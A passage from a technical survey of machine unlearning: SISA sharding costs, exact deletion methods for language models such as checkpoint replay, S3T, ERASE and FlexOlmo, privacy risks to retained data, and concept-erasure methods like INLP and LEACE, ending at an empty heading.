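The predictions use only the number of requests for each dataset, and they come close in every case. So the speed-up on ImageNet is small because there were 39 requests, not because photographs are hard to classify. Mini-ImageNet has the same kind of photographs, but with only four requests, SISA was eight times faster than full retraining. Deleting a fixed percentage of a larger dataset means more requests and therefore a smaller speed-up.

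Bourtoule and colleagues also compared SISA with training a single network on one shard and discarding the rest of the data. Most deletion requests then require no retraining, so with S shards this approach uses about S times less retraining compute than SISA when requests are served one at a time. It is also less accurate than SISA, and the gap grows quickly with the number of shards, so the speed-up has to be weighed against the lost accuracy.

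### Small shards make weaker models

The loss of accuracy depends on the difficulty of the task. ImageNet has about 1,280 images per class, so dividing them among 20 shards leaves each network with 64 per class. Each Purchase network still has more than 6,000 records per class, and each SVHN network has about 3,000 images per digit. A large network with only 64 examples of a class tends to fit those particular images instead of learning what the class looks like. Voting cancels some of the mistakes that the networks make independently, but it can't make up for features that none of them had enough data to learn.

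A single network trained on all of ImageNet had a top-5 accuracy of 92.87 percent, meaning that the correct label was among its five best guesses that often. SISA's loss of 19.45 points is measured against this figure. Across their ImageNet runs, Bourtoule and colleagues found an average loss of 16.14 points when each network's top label counted as one vote. Averaging the networks' full lists of probabilities reduced the loss to 11.77 points, because a network that ranked the correct label second still added to that label's score. On Purchase and SVHN, the two methods did about equally well.

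In Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over five points, even on simple tasks. The loss can be smaller on other data. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports SISA results for predicting income from census records, forest type from map data, and the sentiment of film reviews. Going from 5 to 200 shards lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.2 points. On the forest data, the time to retrain one affected shard fell from 3.4 seconds to about 0.03 seconds.

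In the experiments on SVHN and Purchase, slicing did not affect accuracy as long as training went on for long enough, but it can hurt performance when data is scarce. *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) used a version of SISA with 5 shards and 16 slices to train text classifiers on part of their usual training data, and these classifiers did much worse than an ordinary BERT language model trained on the same amount. According to the paper, this is probably because the model trains on the same few texts several times before each checkpoint and so overfits the current slice.

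Transfer learning recovers much of the lost accuracy. The owner starts every network from a model already trained on public data, so each network only has to learn the final task from its shard. Bourtoule and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small pictures in 100 categories. With ten shards, SISA's top-1 accuracy, which counts only the best guess, was about 4 points below that of a single network adapted in the same way, and its top-5 accuracy was less than 1 point below.

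But this experiment doesn't solve the problem in the ImageNet result, because it used ImageNet as public data from which nobody could ask to have a photograph deleted. If people can withdraw records used to train the starting model, each withdrawal requires retraining that model and then every network built on it.

### Are deletion requests really one in a million?

Bourtoule and colleagues acknowledge that SISA saves time only within a narrow range of deletion rates. In their experiments, sharding stopped helping when requests exceeded about 0.075 percent of the dataset, and slicing when they exceeded about 0.003 percent. They argue that real deletion rates are far lower, around one record in a million, and that large organizations have much larger datasets, so even a narrow range would save them a lot of computation.

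The reply works for datasets like the ones tested. At a rate of one request per million records, ImageNet would receive one or two requests, and SISA would handle one request about 30 times faster than full retraining. But the percentages don't carry over to larger datasets, because the formulas depend on the number of requests. With 20 shards, a dataset of 60 million records would reach the 60-request limit at that rate.

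A dataset of a billion records would receive 1,000 requests. The following calculation is not in the paper but uses only its formulas. If the owner handles the requests as one batch, the chance that a given shard receives none is 0.95^1000, or about 5 in 10²³, so the owner has to retrain all 20. Slicing now saves less than 0.1 percent of the work, because each shard receives about 50 requests and, with 50 slices, the earliest affected slice is usually the first or second.

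Serving the requests one at a time takes the equivalent of 50 full retrainings (1,000 × 1/20). Using 50 slices per shard reduces this to about 34. Weekly batches are not much better. If the requests arrive evenly over a year, each batch contains about 19 and requires retraining 63 percent of the data. Sharding without slicing therefore requires the equivalent of about 33 full retrainings a year, compared with 52 for a company that retrains everything weekly.

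To limit retraining to 5 percent of the data for a batch of 1,000 requests, an owner with a billion records would need about 19,500 shards of about 51,000 records each. This works only if a network trained on 51,000 records is good enough for the task. Dukler, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, note that adding shards reduces the expected computation needed for forgetting but has other drawbacks. One is that every prediction would have to run all 19,500 networks. Datasets with billions of records are common for language models, for which researchers later turned to replay and modular designs.

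The rate of one in a million is doubtful. Bourtoule and colleagues took it from a study by Google employees, Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019). *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* covers Europeans' requests to remove web pages from Google's results for searches of their names, not requests to delete records from a training set. Between May 2014 and May 2019, about 503,000 people asked Google to remove 3.2 million addresses. This is a tiny share of all web pages, but the rate relative to people is much higher. Requests covered between 3 and 20 addresses per thousand internet users, depending on the country. At the average of 6.4 addresses per requester, that is very roughly 500 to 3,000 requesters per million users.

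For a company with one record for each of a million customers, the lower figure would mean about 500 deletions over five years, or eight a month. With 20 shards, a monthly batch of eight would require retraining on about a third of the data, so SISA would still be useful. The higher figure would mean 50 deletions a month, and SISA would save almost nothing. Requests can also come in bursts. In the first two months, people asked Google to remove about 282,000 addresses, three times the later monthly rate.

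An easier procedure could also bring in more requests. In January 2026, California opened a website where residents can tell all registered data brokers to delete their records with a single request. By late November, more than 600,000 people were using it, according to Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*. That is about 1.5 percent of the state's population. These requests go to data brokers, not to owners of trained models, but they show how many people will ask when asking takes little effort.

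SISA works best when the dataset is of moderate size, the task is simple and few people leave at a time. A classifier trained on data from the UK Biobank's half a million participants might meet all three conditions. If five participants withdrew together, an owner who had split the data into 20 shards would have to retrain on about 23 percent of it, or 16 percent with slicing. The amount of computation remains a problem for large models on hard tasks. In *SoK*, a review of 187 works, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) still describe exact unlearning as computationally demanding and often impractical.

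### When requests follow a pattern

The formulas assume that every record is equally likely to be deleted. An owner who knows which records are more likely to be deleted can reduce retraining by grouping them in the same shards. Suppose a tenth of the records produce half of the requests. If the owner puts them all in two of 20 equal shards, a batch of 20 requests requires retraining on about 49 percent of the data on average, compared with 64 percent under a random split. The saving is larger if some records can never be deleted, because shards that contain only those records never need retraining.

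Bourtoule and colleagues tried this with SVHN, assuming for the test that the images came from three countries. People in the country with the most requests were ten times as likely to withdraw as people in the country with the fewest. The program sorts records by their chance of withdrawal and starts a new shard whenever the expected number of requests reaches a set limit, so records that are likely to be withdrawn end up in small shards. They report that this reduced expected retraining, while accuracy fell from 95.7 to 94.4 percent.

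Grouping people this way can also make a model less fair. Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out that the people most likely to request deletion may belong to marginalized groups. If their records are concentrated in a few small shards, most of the networks learn little about them, and those networks can outvote the rest.

SISA can lose its savings when deletion requests follow a pattern the owner did not plan for. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) considers requests to delete a whole category of images. A random split puts some of those images in every slice of every shard, so SISA has to repeat all of its training. Grouping the categories by slice helps if the owner can predict which category will be deleted. *IDSISA* (2026), a variant that adds influence scores and distillation (training one model on another's outputs),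 had to retrain all ten shards for two requests in a series of eight designed to stress the method by targeting particular classes.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that SISA's guarantee of exact forgetting can fail when people decide whether to request deletion after looking at the published model. Suppose people can tell from the model's answers which shard contains their record, and everyone in shard 1 requests deletion. The updated ensemble then has an empty shard, and the remaining records stay in the others. A fresh run would spread those records over every shard, so it would almost never produce this ensemble. The deletions reveal something about the original split, and the networks that were not retrained still reflect that split.

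The paper constructs a case where this happens even if only the combined vote is public. It also demonstrates the failure on three standard image datasets when the individual networks are public. SISA's guarantee still holds if the deletion requests don't depend on anything the owner has published. Adding differential privacy reduced the problem in the experiments but lowered accuracy slightly further. It also brings back the noise that SISA was meant to avoid.

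## Exact deletion in language models, 2024 to 2026

Retraining a large language model from scratch costs far too much to do for one person's deletion request. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Running continuously, 100,000 of these chips would need more than three months to do that. Retraining the model every month would cost almost $6 billion a year.

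Newer models may cost more to train. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's, but many models have no estimate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though this covers everything the company runs, not just training.

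SISA would train a weaker network on each shard of the data and require running all of them for every answer. Researchers have therefore tried to repeat only the end of a single long training run, or to train only a minority of the parameters on data that people might withdraw.

### Rerunning the end of training

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) presents a system that deletes a record by returning to a checkpoint saved before the record was used and repeating the later training steps without it. For example, if a 1,000-step run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and first uses the record at step 730, the system goes back to step 700 and repeats the last 300 steps. It reproduces the intended result bit for bit.

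During training, the program logs the records in each small batch and their order, along with the random seed, the learning rate (the step size), and the step the batch belonged to. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log took up 4 megabytes and a single checkpoint 11 gigabytes, so the storage needed depends mostly on how many checkpoints the owner keeps.

When a deletion request arrives, the program finds the first step that used the record, loads the last checkpoint before that step, and repeats the rest of the run with the logged seeds and learning rates. It fills the deleted record's slot with a dummy text that has zero weight, so every other record stays in its original batch. The loss has to be a sum over the batch, because with an average, removing one record from a batch of four could change the divisor from four to three and enlarge the effect of the other three records.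 If a step has no records left, the program skips it, because the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) can change the parameters even when the gradient is zero.

Abdullah X excluded the same records from the training of a 160-million-parameter model in three ways. The first left the removed records' slots blank, the second used smaller batches, and the third repacked the remaining records into full batches. Each method produced different parameters. All three are reasonable ways to train on the retain set, so an owner who promises exact forgetting has to say which one is the reference.

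Replay meets the definition of exact forgetting if the reference is training with blank slots, because the order and the seeds did not depend on what the deleted record contained, and a fresh run could have drawn the same ones. Matching every bit is more than the definition requires, since a rerun from the clean checkpoint with a little random variation would also have the right distribution. But an exact match lets an auditor repeat the rerun and compare the results. The auditor still has to trust the log, because an owner who controls both the log and its recorded checksum could replace both.

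### Why a few scattered records cost almost a full run

Let the run have T positions, each used by one record, and let m of those records, placed at random, be the ones to delete. They split the other T − m positions into m + 1 stretches: one before the first deleted record, one after the last, and the rest in between. No stretch is favored over another, so each has an expected length of (T − m)/(m + 1). Only the stretch before the first deleted record escapes the rerun. The expected share of the run to repeat is therefore

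1 − (T − m)/(T(m + 1)) = m(T + 1)/(T(m + 1)) ≈ m/(m + 1)

On average, replay repeats 50 percent of the training run to delete one record, 95.2 percent for 20 and 99.5 percent for 203. These figures assume a checkpoint immediately before the first deleted record, so the share is a little higher with ordinary checkpoints. Serving 20 requests one at a time would take about half a run each, or ten full runs in total. As with SISA, the size of the dataset hardly affects the share. For a batch of up to 20 requests, SISA with 20 shards would retrain on much less of the data, but replay produces a single network trained on all the remaining data.

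The formula also assumes that training uses each record once. If training makes several passes over the data, every record appears in the first pass, on average halfway through. With E passes, deleting even a single record then means repeating an average of 1 − 1/(2E) of the run. This is 90 percent for five passes and 96 percent for the twelve passes used to train GPT-2.

The main experiment went as the formula predicts. Abdullah X took Pythia 2.8B, a finished open model, trained it further on 20,256 short passages, and then deleted a random 5 percent of them. The replay matched a separate reference run in all 2,775,208,960 parameters and in the optimizer's internal state. The replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training, because one of the 1,013 deleted passages had come up almost immediately and the program had to start again from the beginning. The reference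 run used largely the same code as the replay, so the match would not reveal a mistake common to both.

Replay takes less compute when the deleted records are close together and late in the training run. In the 160-million-parameter model, deleting 203 late records meant repeating 40.8 percent of the steps, less than the average for one record at a random position. An owner could therefore put data with an expiring license at the end of training. The drawback is that models remember late data best and tend to forget what they saw only early on, as in the *Hubble* experiments.

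This was all done on one graphics processor with fixed software. A run like Grok 4's spreads each step over many chips, and the order in which they add up their results can change the last digits. Nobody has yet shown that replay stays exact to the bit in such a run. The owner must also have kept the log and the checkpoints from the start. Pythia's original training had no such log, so only the 20,256 passages added later could be deleted exactly.

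### Layers that an owner can switch off

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to delete fine-tuning data without immediate retraining. The method, S3T, builds on LoRA, which keeps the pretrained parameters fixed and trains a small correction that is added to them. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA replaces W with W + XᵀY, where X and Y might each have 8 rows of 4,096 numbers. Fine-tuning then adjusts about 65,000 numbers in that layer instead of nearly 17 million.

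S3T divides the fine-tuning data into shards and slices, like SISA. Within a shard, the program trains the correction in the top layer on slice 1 and freezes it. It then trains the correction one layer down on slices 1 and 2, freezes that, and continues downward. The third correction depends only on slices 1 to 3. If someone withdraws a record from slice 3, the owner sets the third correction and all later ones to zero and can use the model again immediately.

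The withdrawn record has no influence on the resulting model, but a fully retrained model would also have learned from the rest of slice 3 and from every later slice. S3T postpones that retraining, so the model is weaker in the meantime.

A withdrawal from slice 1 would switch off every correction in the shard. To guard against this, the owner trains several copies on different orderings of the slices and uses whichever copy has lost the least. How long the system lasts is then a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect a full set. Take m shards of L slices, with requests falling evenly on all of them. SISA without retraining fails once requests have hit the first slice of every shard, which takes on average

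mL · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

requests. S3T with L orderings, each starting with a different slice, fails only after requests have hit all mL slices, so the sum runs up to 1/(mL) instead. For five shards of 32 slices, this gives about 365 requests for SISA and 905 for S3T. With only eight orderings per shard, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured 1.6 times as many requests as SISA could take.

A model can survive a deletion request and still get worse. With 32 slices, the chance that one ordering still has its first eight slices intact after ten requests to its shard is (24/32)¹⁰, or about 6 percent. With eight orderings, the chance that at least one does is at most 45 percent, and the owner has to train all eight before the first request arrives.

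Before any deletions, S3T's models are about as good as ordinary fine-tuned ones. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, scored 43.6 percent on the general-knowledge test MMLU after fine-tuning with S3T and 43.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. But it had already scored 41.3 percent before any fine-tuning. Nearly all of that knowledge came from pretraining, which S3T doesn't apply to, so only the fine-tuning data can be deleted exactly.

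### Examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning

A language model can also learn a task from a few worked examples placed before the question, which is called in-context learning. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so to forget an example, the owner only has to stop including it. *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an exact deletion method called ERASE.

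Choosing the examples is the difficult part, because good selection methods sort all the available records into clusters and use the one nearest the center of each. A record that never appears in the prompt can therefore still affect which others do, and exact forgetting requires choosing again as if the deleted record had never been there. ERASE clusters with Ginart and colleagues' method, which rounds the centers to a coarse grid so that most deletions change nothing. The chance that a deletion does change something is inversely proportional to the number of records, while the work of clustering again is proportional to it, so the expected computation per deletion doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

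Every question now costs more, however, because the model has to read the examples each time. On a task that asks whether statements about sports are plausible, Muresanu and colleagues estimated that forgetting one record by fine-tuning again takes 71 trillion operations on average. A question takes 7.0 billion operations with the fine-tuned model and 20.7 billion with two examples in the prompt. The methods therefore cost the same at

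71 trillion / (20.7 billion − 7.0 billion) ≈ 5,200 questions per deletion request

With four examples in the prompt, the break-even point falls to about 2,600 questions per deletion request. A service that answers a million questions a day would need almost 200 deletion requests a day before the two-example prompt used less compute than fine-tuning. The threshold is even higher if the owner collects requests and fine-tunes once for the whole batch. The prompt method makes more sense for something like a hospital's internal tool, which has sensitive records and few users.

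On 15 difficult tasks, ERASE did about as well as fine-tuning on several and clearly worse on others, and Muresanu and colleagues could not predict on which tasks it would do worse. ERASE can exactly delete the task examples, but the same text may also have been in the model's pretraining data, whose influence ERASE cannot exactly remove.

### A separate expert for each data owner

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the other designs because it makes some of the data used for continued pretraining removable. It starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner, such as a news publisher, trains a copy on 50 billion tokens of its own text, then sends back the resulting parameters but keeps the text.

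The combined model is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, each layer passes every token through one block of parameters called a feedforward network. In the combined model, each layer has several of these blocks, called experts, and a router that selects which ones to use. The router has a list of numbers rᵢ for each expert. It scores the expert by computing the dot product rᵢ · x, where x is the model's current representation of the token, and the layer combines the outputs of the four highest-scoring experts. During training, an owner changes only its own expert and rᵢ. The public expert and the rest of the model stay frozen, which keeps independently trained experts similar enough to work together.

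The owner of the combined model can delete a publisher's whole dataset by removing that publisher's expert and its rᵢ. No other parameters were trained on the publisher's text, so nothing needs retraining. However, Shi and colleagues offer an optional step that tunes the whole router on public data after merging. During this step, each expert's output influences the other experts' router entries, so exact deletion would require repeating the step without the removed expert. Skipping the step avoids this problem and lowers the average score over 31 tasks only from 52.4 to 51.3, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

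Training the experts separately sacrifices some performance. In a smaller test with four datasets, *FlexOlmo* scored 47.8 on average. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data at once scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with about twice as much. Using several experts also increases the computation needed for each answer. A version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

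Removing the news expert lowered the score for writing news articles and barely changed the others. The loss can't be very large, because the full *FlexOlmo* scored 80.7 on news writing and the public model alone scored 76.0, even though the researchers had filtered news out of its training data. In mathematics, however, the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5, so removing the mathematics expert would probably remove most of the ability.

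Shi and colleagues also tested how much of the mathematics data the model would repeat. They gave it the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents and counted a document as extracted if the model continued it almost word for word in any of ten attempts. They extracted 0.7 percent of the documents, compared with 0.1 percent from a model that had not been trained on them. They advise owners of private data to train their experts with differential privacy.

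*FlexOlmo* suits an owner who withdraws everything at once. If one journalist wants one article removed, somebody has to retrain the news expert on the rest of its 50 billion tokens or drop all the news. The public web text can't be deleted without starting over, because every expert was built from the model trained on it. Most people's personal data would be in that public text, and they have no contract that would put it in a separate expert.

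### Deletion can expose the people who stay

Even perfect retraining can harm people who did not request deletion. Borkar and colleagues found that retrained versions of GPT-2 revealed email addresses that earlier versions had not revealed. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) show that the problem comes from the definition of exact forgetting rather than from any particular method.

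In their simplest example, five colleagues earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand dollars, and their employer publishes the median, 50. Alice, who earns 70, asks for her record to be deleted. With four salaries left, the employer publishes the lower of the middle two, which is 40. Alice has now learned another colleague's exact salary, which she could not have learned without deleting her own.

An exact median is arguably careless to publish even once, because it is always somebody's salary. Cohen and colleagues address this objection with a statistic that is safe to publish once but not after every deletion. Each record is a number, and the statistic counts the distinct numbers whose frequency leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One person can change the count by at most one, so a little random noise protects everybody.

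Suppose an attacker has planted 30 records with the number 7 and wants to know whether Bob's record is also a 7. There are 31 sevens if it is and 30 if it isn't, and neither total leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker deletes two of the planted records, bringing the total to 29 or 28. Only 29 leaves a remainder of 2, so the statistic now counts the number 7 only if Bob's record is a 7. Deleting a third planted record restores the original remainders, so the attacker can ask another question.

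The noise would hide the answer to a question about Bob alone. But the attacker can plant records for every number and ask how many of the unknown records are in each of several large groups of numbers. With enough overlapping groups, the attacker can work out almost all the unknown records, unless the noise is at least on the order of the square root of how many of them there are.

This version requires far more planted records than there are victims. Cohen and colleagues then build the attacker's questions into the statistic, so that each deletion reveals the answers to the next set. The attacker can then recover nearly everything even if the number of planted records grows arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. Any procedure that matches retraining must reveal the same answers, however it computes them.

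The result proves that exact forgetting can't guarantee the privacy of the people whose data remains. But the statistics are contrived, and nobody has carried out this attack on a language model, so Borkar and colleagues' results on email addresses are better evidence of how much a real model would reveal.

Cohen and colleagues propose that deletion must also be "undeleted-safe", meaning that someone with only the original output and the deleted records must be able to convincingly imitate everything the owner publishes afterward. The later outputs then reveal nothing further about the people who stayed. A published sum passes, because anyone can subtract the deleted values from it. The exact median fails, because the new value comes from a record the observer didn't have.

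An owner who ignores every deletion request also meets the requirement, because they publish nothing new. The requirement therefore has to be combined with exact forgetting and can't replace it. Combining the two is fairly easy for models that depend on the data through a few sums, because the owner can publish the sums once with noise and subtract each deleted record. Replaying a language model from a checkpoint doesn't give the same assurance, because the rerun trains on the remaining records again.

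Removing an expert from a published *FlexOlmo* model passes the test, as long as the owner does not retune the router. Anyone who downloaded the original could already have removed the expert from their own copy, so they learn nothing new from the smaller model. They can also keep the original, which still contains the deleted expert.

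## Erasing a concept from representations, 2016 to 2026

Nobody could list all the training examples that teach a model about gender, because a large share of English text contains "he", "she" or a first name. Researchers who wanted to remove gender from a trained model therefore changed its representations, the numbers it computes. *Concept erasure* transforms representations so that a given class of classifiers can no longer predict a concept from them. Most of this work aimed to reduce social bias, and its guarantees don't cover training data.

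### Gender in word vectors

A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word, whatever sentence it appears in. Words used in similar contexts have similar vectors, and differences between vectors often match relationships between words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point near "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the same arithmetic turns "computer programmer" into "homemaker" in vectors trained on Google News. They wanted to remove such stereotypes while keeping the association between "queen" and "female".

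They took the differences between the vectors of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and computed the direction g that accounts for most of the variation among them. For every word that isn't gendered by definition, the program then replaces the vector w with

w − (w · g) g

and rescales it to its original length. "Nurse" now has no component along g. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally far from both.

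Crowd workers judged 19 percent of the top 150 "she–he" analogies from the original vectors to be gender stereotypes, compared with 6 percent from the edited vectors. The edit changed scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy by at most 0.4 points.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained after the edit. "Nurse" is now as close to "he" as to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the edit barely changes the distances between such words. Gonen and Goldberg trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 words that had been most strongly gendered. It correctly predicted the former gender of 89 percent of the rest, compared with 98 percent before the edit. The usual measure of bias was the component along g, which the edit sets to zero by construction, so a perfect score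 didn't show that the gender information had been removed.

### Projecting out one classifier after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from data instead of picking word pairs by hand. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), first trains a linear classifier to predict the concept. The classifier gives each representation x a score w · x + b, so it uses only the component of x along w. The program removes that component from every representation:

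x − (w · x) w / ‖w‖²

The classifier can no longer detect the concept, but a new one often can by using another direction. The program therefore trains a second classifier on the edited representations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Before the edit, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100 percent accuracy. Removing ten directions taken from word pairs lowered accuracy to 80.7 percent, while INLP lowered it to 54.4 percent after ten rounds and 49.3 percent after 35.

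A small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy, but a different nonlinear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance. One classifier's failure to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that others will also fail.

Repeated projection also damages other information. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds to remove gender from BERT's 768-number representations of short biographies, and the accuracy of predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages protected word vectors against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the vectors less.

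### When a linear classifier can't beat a constant guess

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained why the averages matter. They proved that the covariance between the representation x and the concept label z is zero if and only if no linear classifier can predict z from x with a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression.

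The proof is short if z is +1 for half the records and −1 for the other half. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average representations of the two groups. Then

Cov(x, z) = ½ (μ₊ − μ₋)

so the covariance is zero exactly when the groups have the same average.

If the averages are equal, any linear classifier has the same average score s in both groups. Because the loss is convex, each group's average loss is at least the loss at s. Giving every record the score s is therefore at least as good as using the classifier.

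Now suppose the averages differ. For balanced labels, the best constant score under the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−zs)) is s = 0, where the slope of the loss is −z/2. The gradient with respect to the classifier's weights w is −½ Cov(x, z). The covariance isn't zero because the averages differ, so moving w a small step along it gives the classifier a lower loss than the best constant score. Belrose and colleagues prove the same result for unbalanced labels and any number of categories.

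### The smallest edit that works

Many edits bring the covariance to zero, including one that replaces every representation with zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does it with the smallest mean squared change that any affine edit can achieve. An affine edit multiplies x by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. If μ is the mean of x and Σ its covariance matrix, the formula is

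LEACE(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

The matrix W = Σ^(−1/2) "whitens" the data, which means that it makes the variance the same in every direction. P keeps only the part of the whitened data that lies in the directions that covary with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from x. For a concept with two values and c = Cov(x, z), this simplifies to

LEACE(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

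as long as Σ can be inverted.

Take representations of just two numbers, with mean zero, balanced labels, and

Σ = [[3, 1], [1, 1]],  c = (1, 0)

One way to produce such data is to draw two independent random numbers u and v, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and set x₁ = z + u + v and x₂ = u, so that only x₁ covaries with the concept.

The inverse of Σ is ½ · [[1, −1], [−1, 3]], so cᵀΣ⁻¹x = ½(x₁ − x₂) and cᵀΣ⁻¹c = ½. The formula subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first coordinate and leaves the second alone:

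LEACE(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₂)

The mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂)², which is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Deleting the first coordinate also brings the covariance to zero, but the mean squared change is then the average of x₁², which is 3.

No affine edit does better, because each edited coordinate must have zero covariance with the label. The combination a·x₁ + b·x₂ has covariance a with the label, so a must be zero and only multiples of x₂ are allowed. The multiple closest to x₁ on average has coefficient Cov(x₁, x₂)/Var(x₂) = 1, so the best edit replaces x₁ with x₂ and leaves x₂ unchanged. In effect, LEACE rebuilds the part of x₁ that x₂ also contains, which deletion discards. Each coordinate is a separate regression, so the same edit is best however the coordinates are weighted.

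On the same data, INLP removes everything. A least-squares classifier uses x₁ − x₂, because subtracting x₂ cancels the noise u. Projecting out this direction replaces both coordinates with their average, which still has a covariance of ½ with the label, so a second round deletes what is left.

LEACE also has side effects. It removes z + v, although v is unrelated to the concept, because it can't separate the two. If each record's label is known when the edit is applied, the program can subtract z alone. Belrose and colleagues call this version Oracle LEACE.

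| Edit | Result | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 |
| Deleting the first coordinate | (0, x₂) | 3 |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 2 |
| Oracle LEACE | (x₁ − z, x₂) | 1 |

Belrose and colleagues used both INLP and LEACE to erase 18 part-of-speech categories, such as noun and verb, from a layer of BERT. LEACE removed 17 of the layer's 768 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a classifier able to do better than guessing.

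Because LEACE changes so little, it can be applied at every layer of a language model. Belrose and colleagues fit the edits one layer at a time, each to activations already edited at the earlier layers. Erasing part of speech this way raised the loss of Meta's LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions instead left it at 0.69, so the model must rely on part-of-speech information. The loss of Pythia 6.9B rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 bits for predicting tokens from their overall frequency alone. This suggests that the edits disrupted more than grammar.

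### What the theorem leaves open

A nonlinear classifier can still tell two groups apart when their average representations are equal. Suppose a representation is a single number, which is always 2 or −2 for one group and always 1 or −1 for the other, with both signs equally likely. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but a classifier that uses the number's absolute value can identify the group every time.

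Even a linear rule can guess correctly more often than chance, because the theorem concerns loss, not the number of right answers. Suppose the first group has the value 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, and the second group has the same values with the signs reversed. Both averages are again zero, but the rule "a positive number means the first group" is right 75 percent of the time. Logistic regression wouldn't find this rule, because its rare mistakes are large enough to cancel the gain from its correct answers. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about classifiers that rank records, and note that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the edit and may not hold on new data.

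Erasing a concept is harder when it is correlated with information the task requires. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on biographies, where a classifier trained on BERT's original representations recognized some professions better in women and others better in men, with a typical gap of 0.198. Applying LEACE reduced the gap to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE equalizes the average representations of women and men across all professions, but not among nurses or among surgeons. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem and trained each INLP classifier within a single profession.

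He and colleagues proved that an edit can't equalize the averages both overall and within each group without losing the task. Their main example is a set of chest X-rays that a hospital wants to share as representations. The recipients should be able to detect a collapsed lung but not whether the patient has a chest tube, and the two often occur together. Let p₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, and p₀ the share among patients without one. Suppose an edit has made tube status irrelevant to the averages within each diagnosis, so that all patients with a collapsed lung have the average m₁ and all others m₀. The overall averages of patients with and without a tube then differ by

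(p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)

If p₁ and p₀ are different, this is zero only when m₁ = m₀, and then no linear classifier can detect the collapsed lung.

After LEACE was applied to the X-ray representations, He and colleagues' attack found tubes less accurately than guessing from the diagnosis, but tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A variant of LEACE that equalizes the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the accuracy lost to LEACE, with about as much leakage within each group. This variant allows tubes to be partly predictable from the diagnosis itself. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds to LEACE the condition that the covariance with the task must stay the same. He and colleagues' argument implies that this method must leave some of the concept readable within groups whenever concept and task are correlated.

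LEACE also acts on activations and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. An owner can merge the edit into the next layer's weights, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with INLP to study a simple classifier. But the earlier layers still compute the concept, and anyone with the original weights can run the model without the edit. In the terms used for language models, the edit is closer to suppression than to removal.

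### Nonlinear erasure

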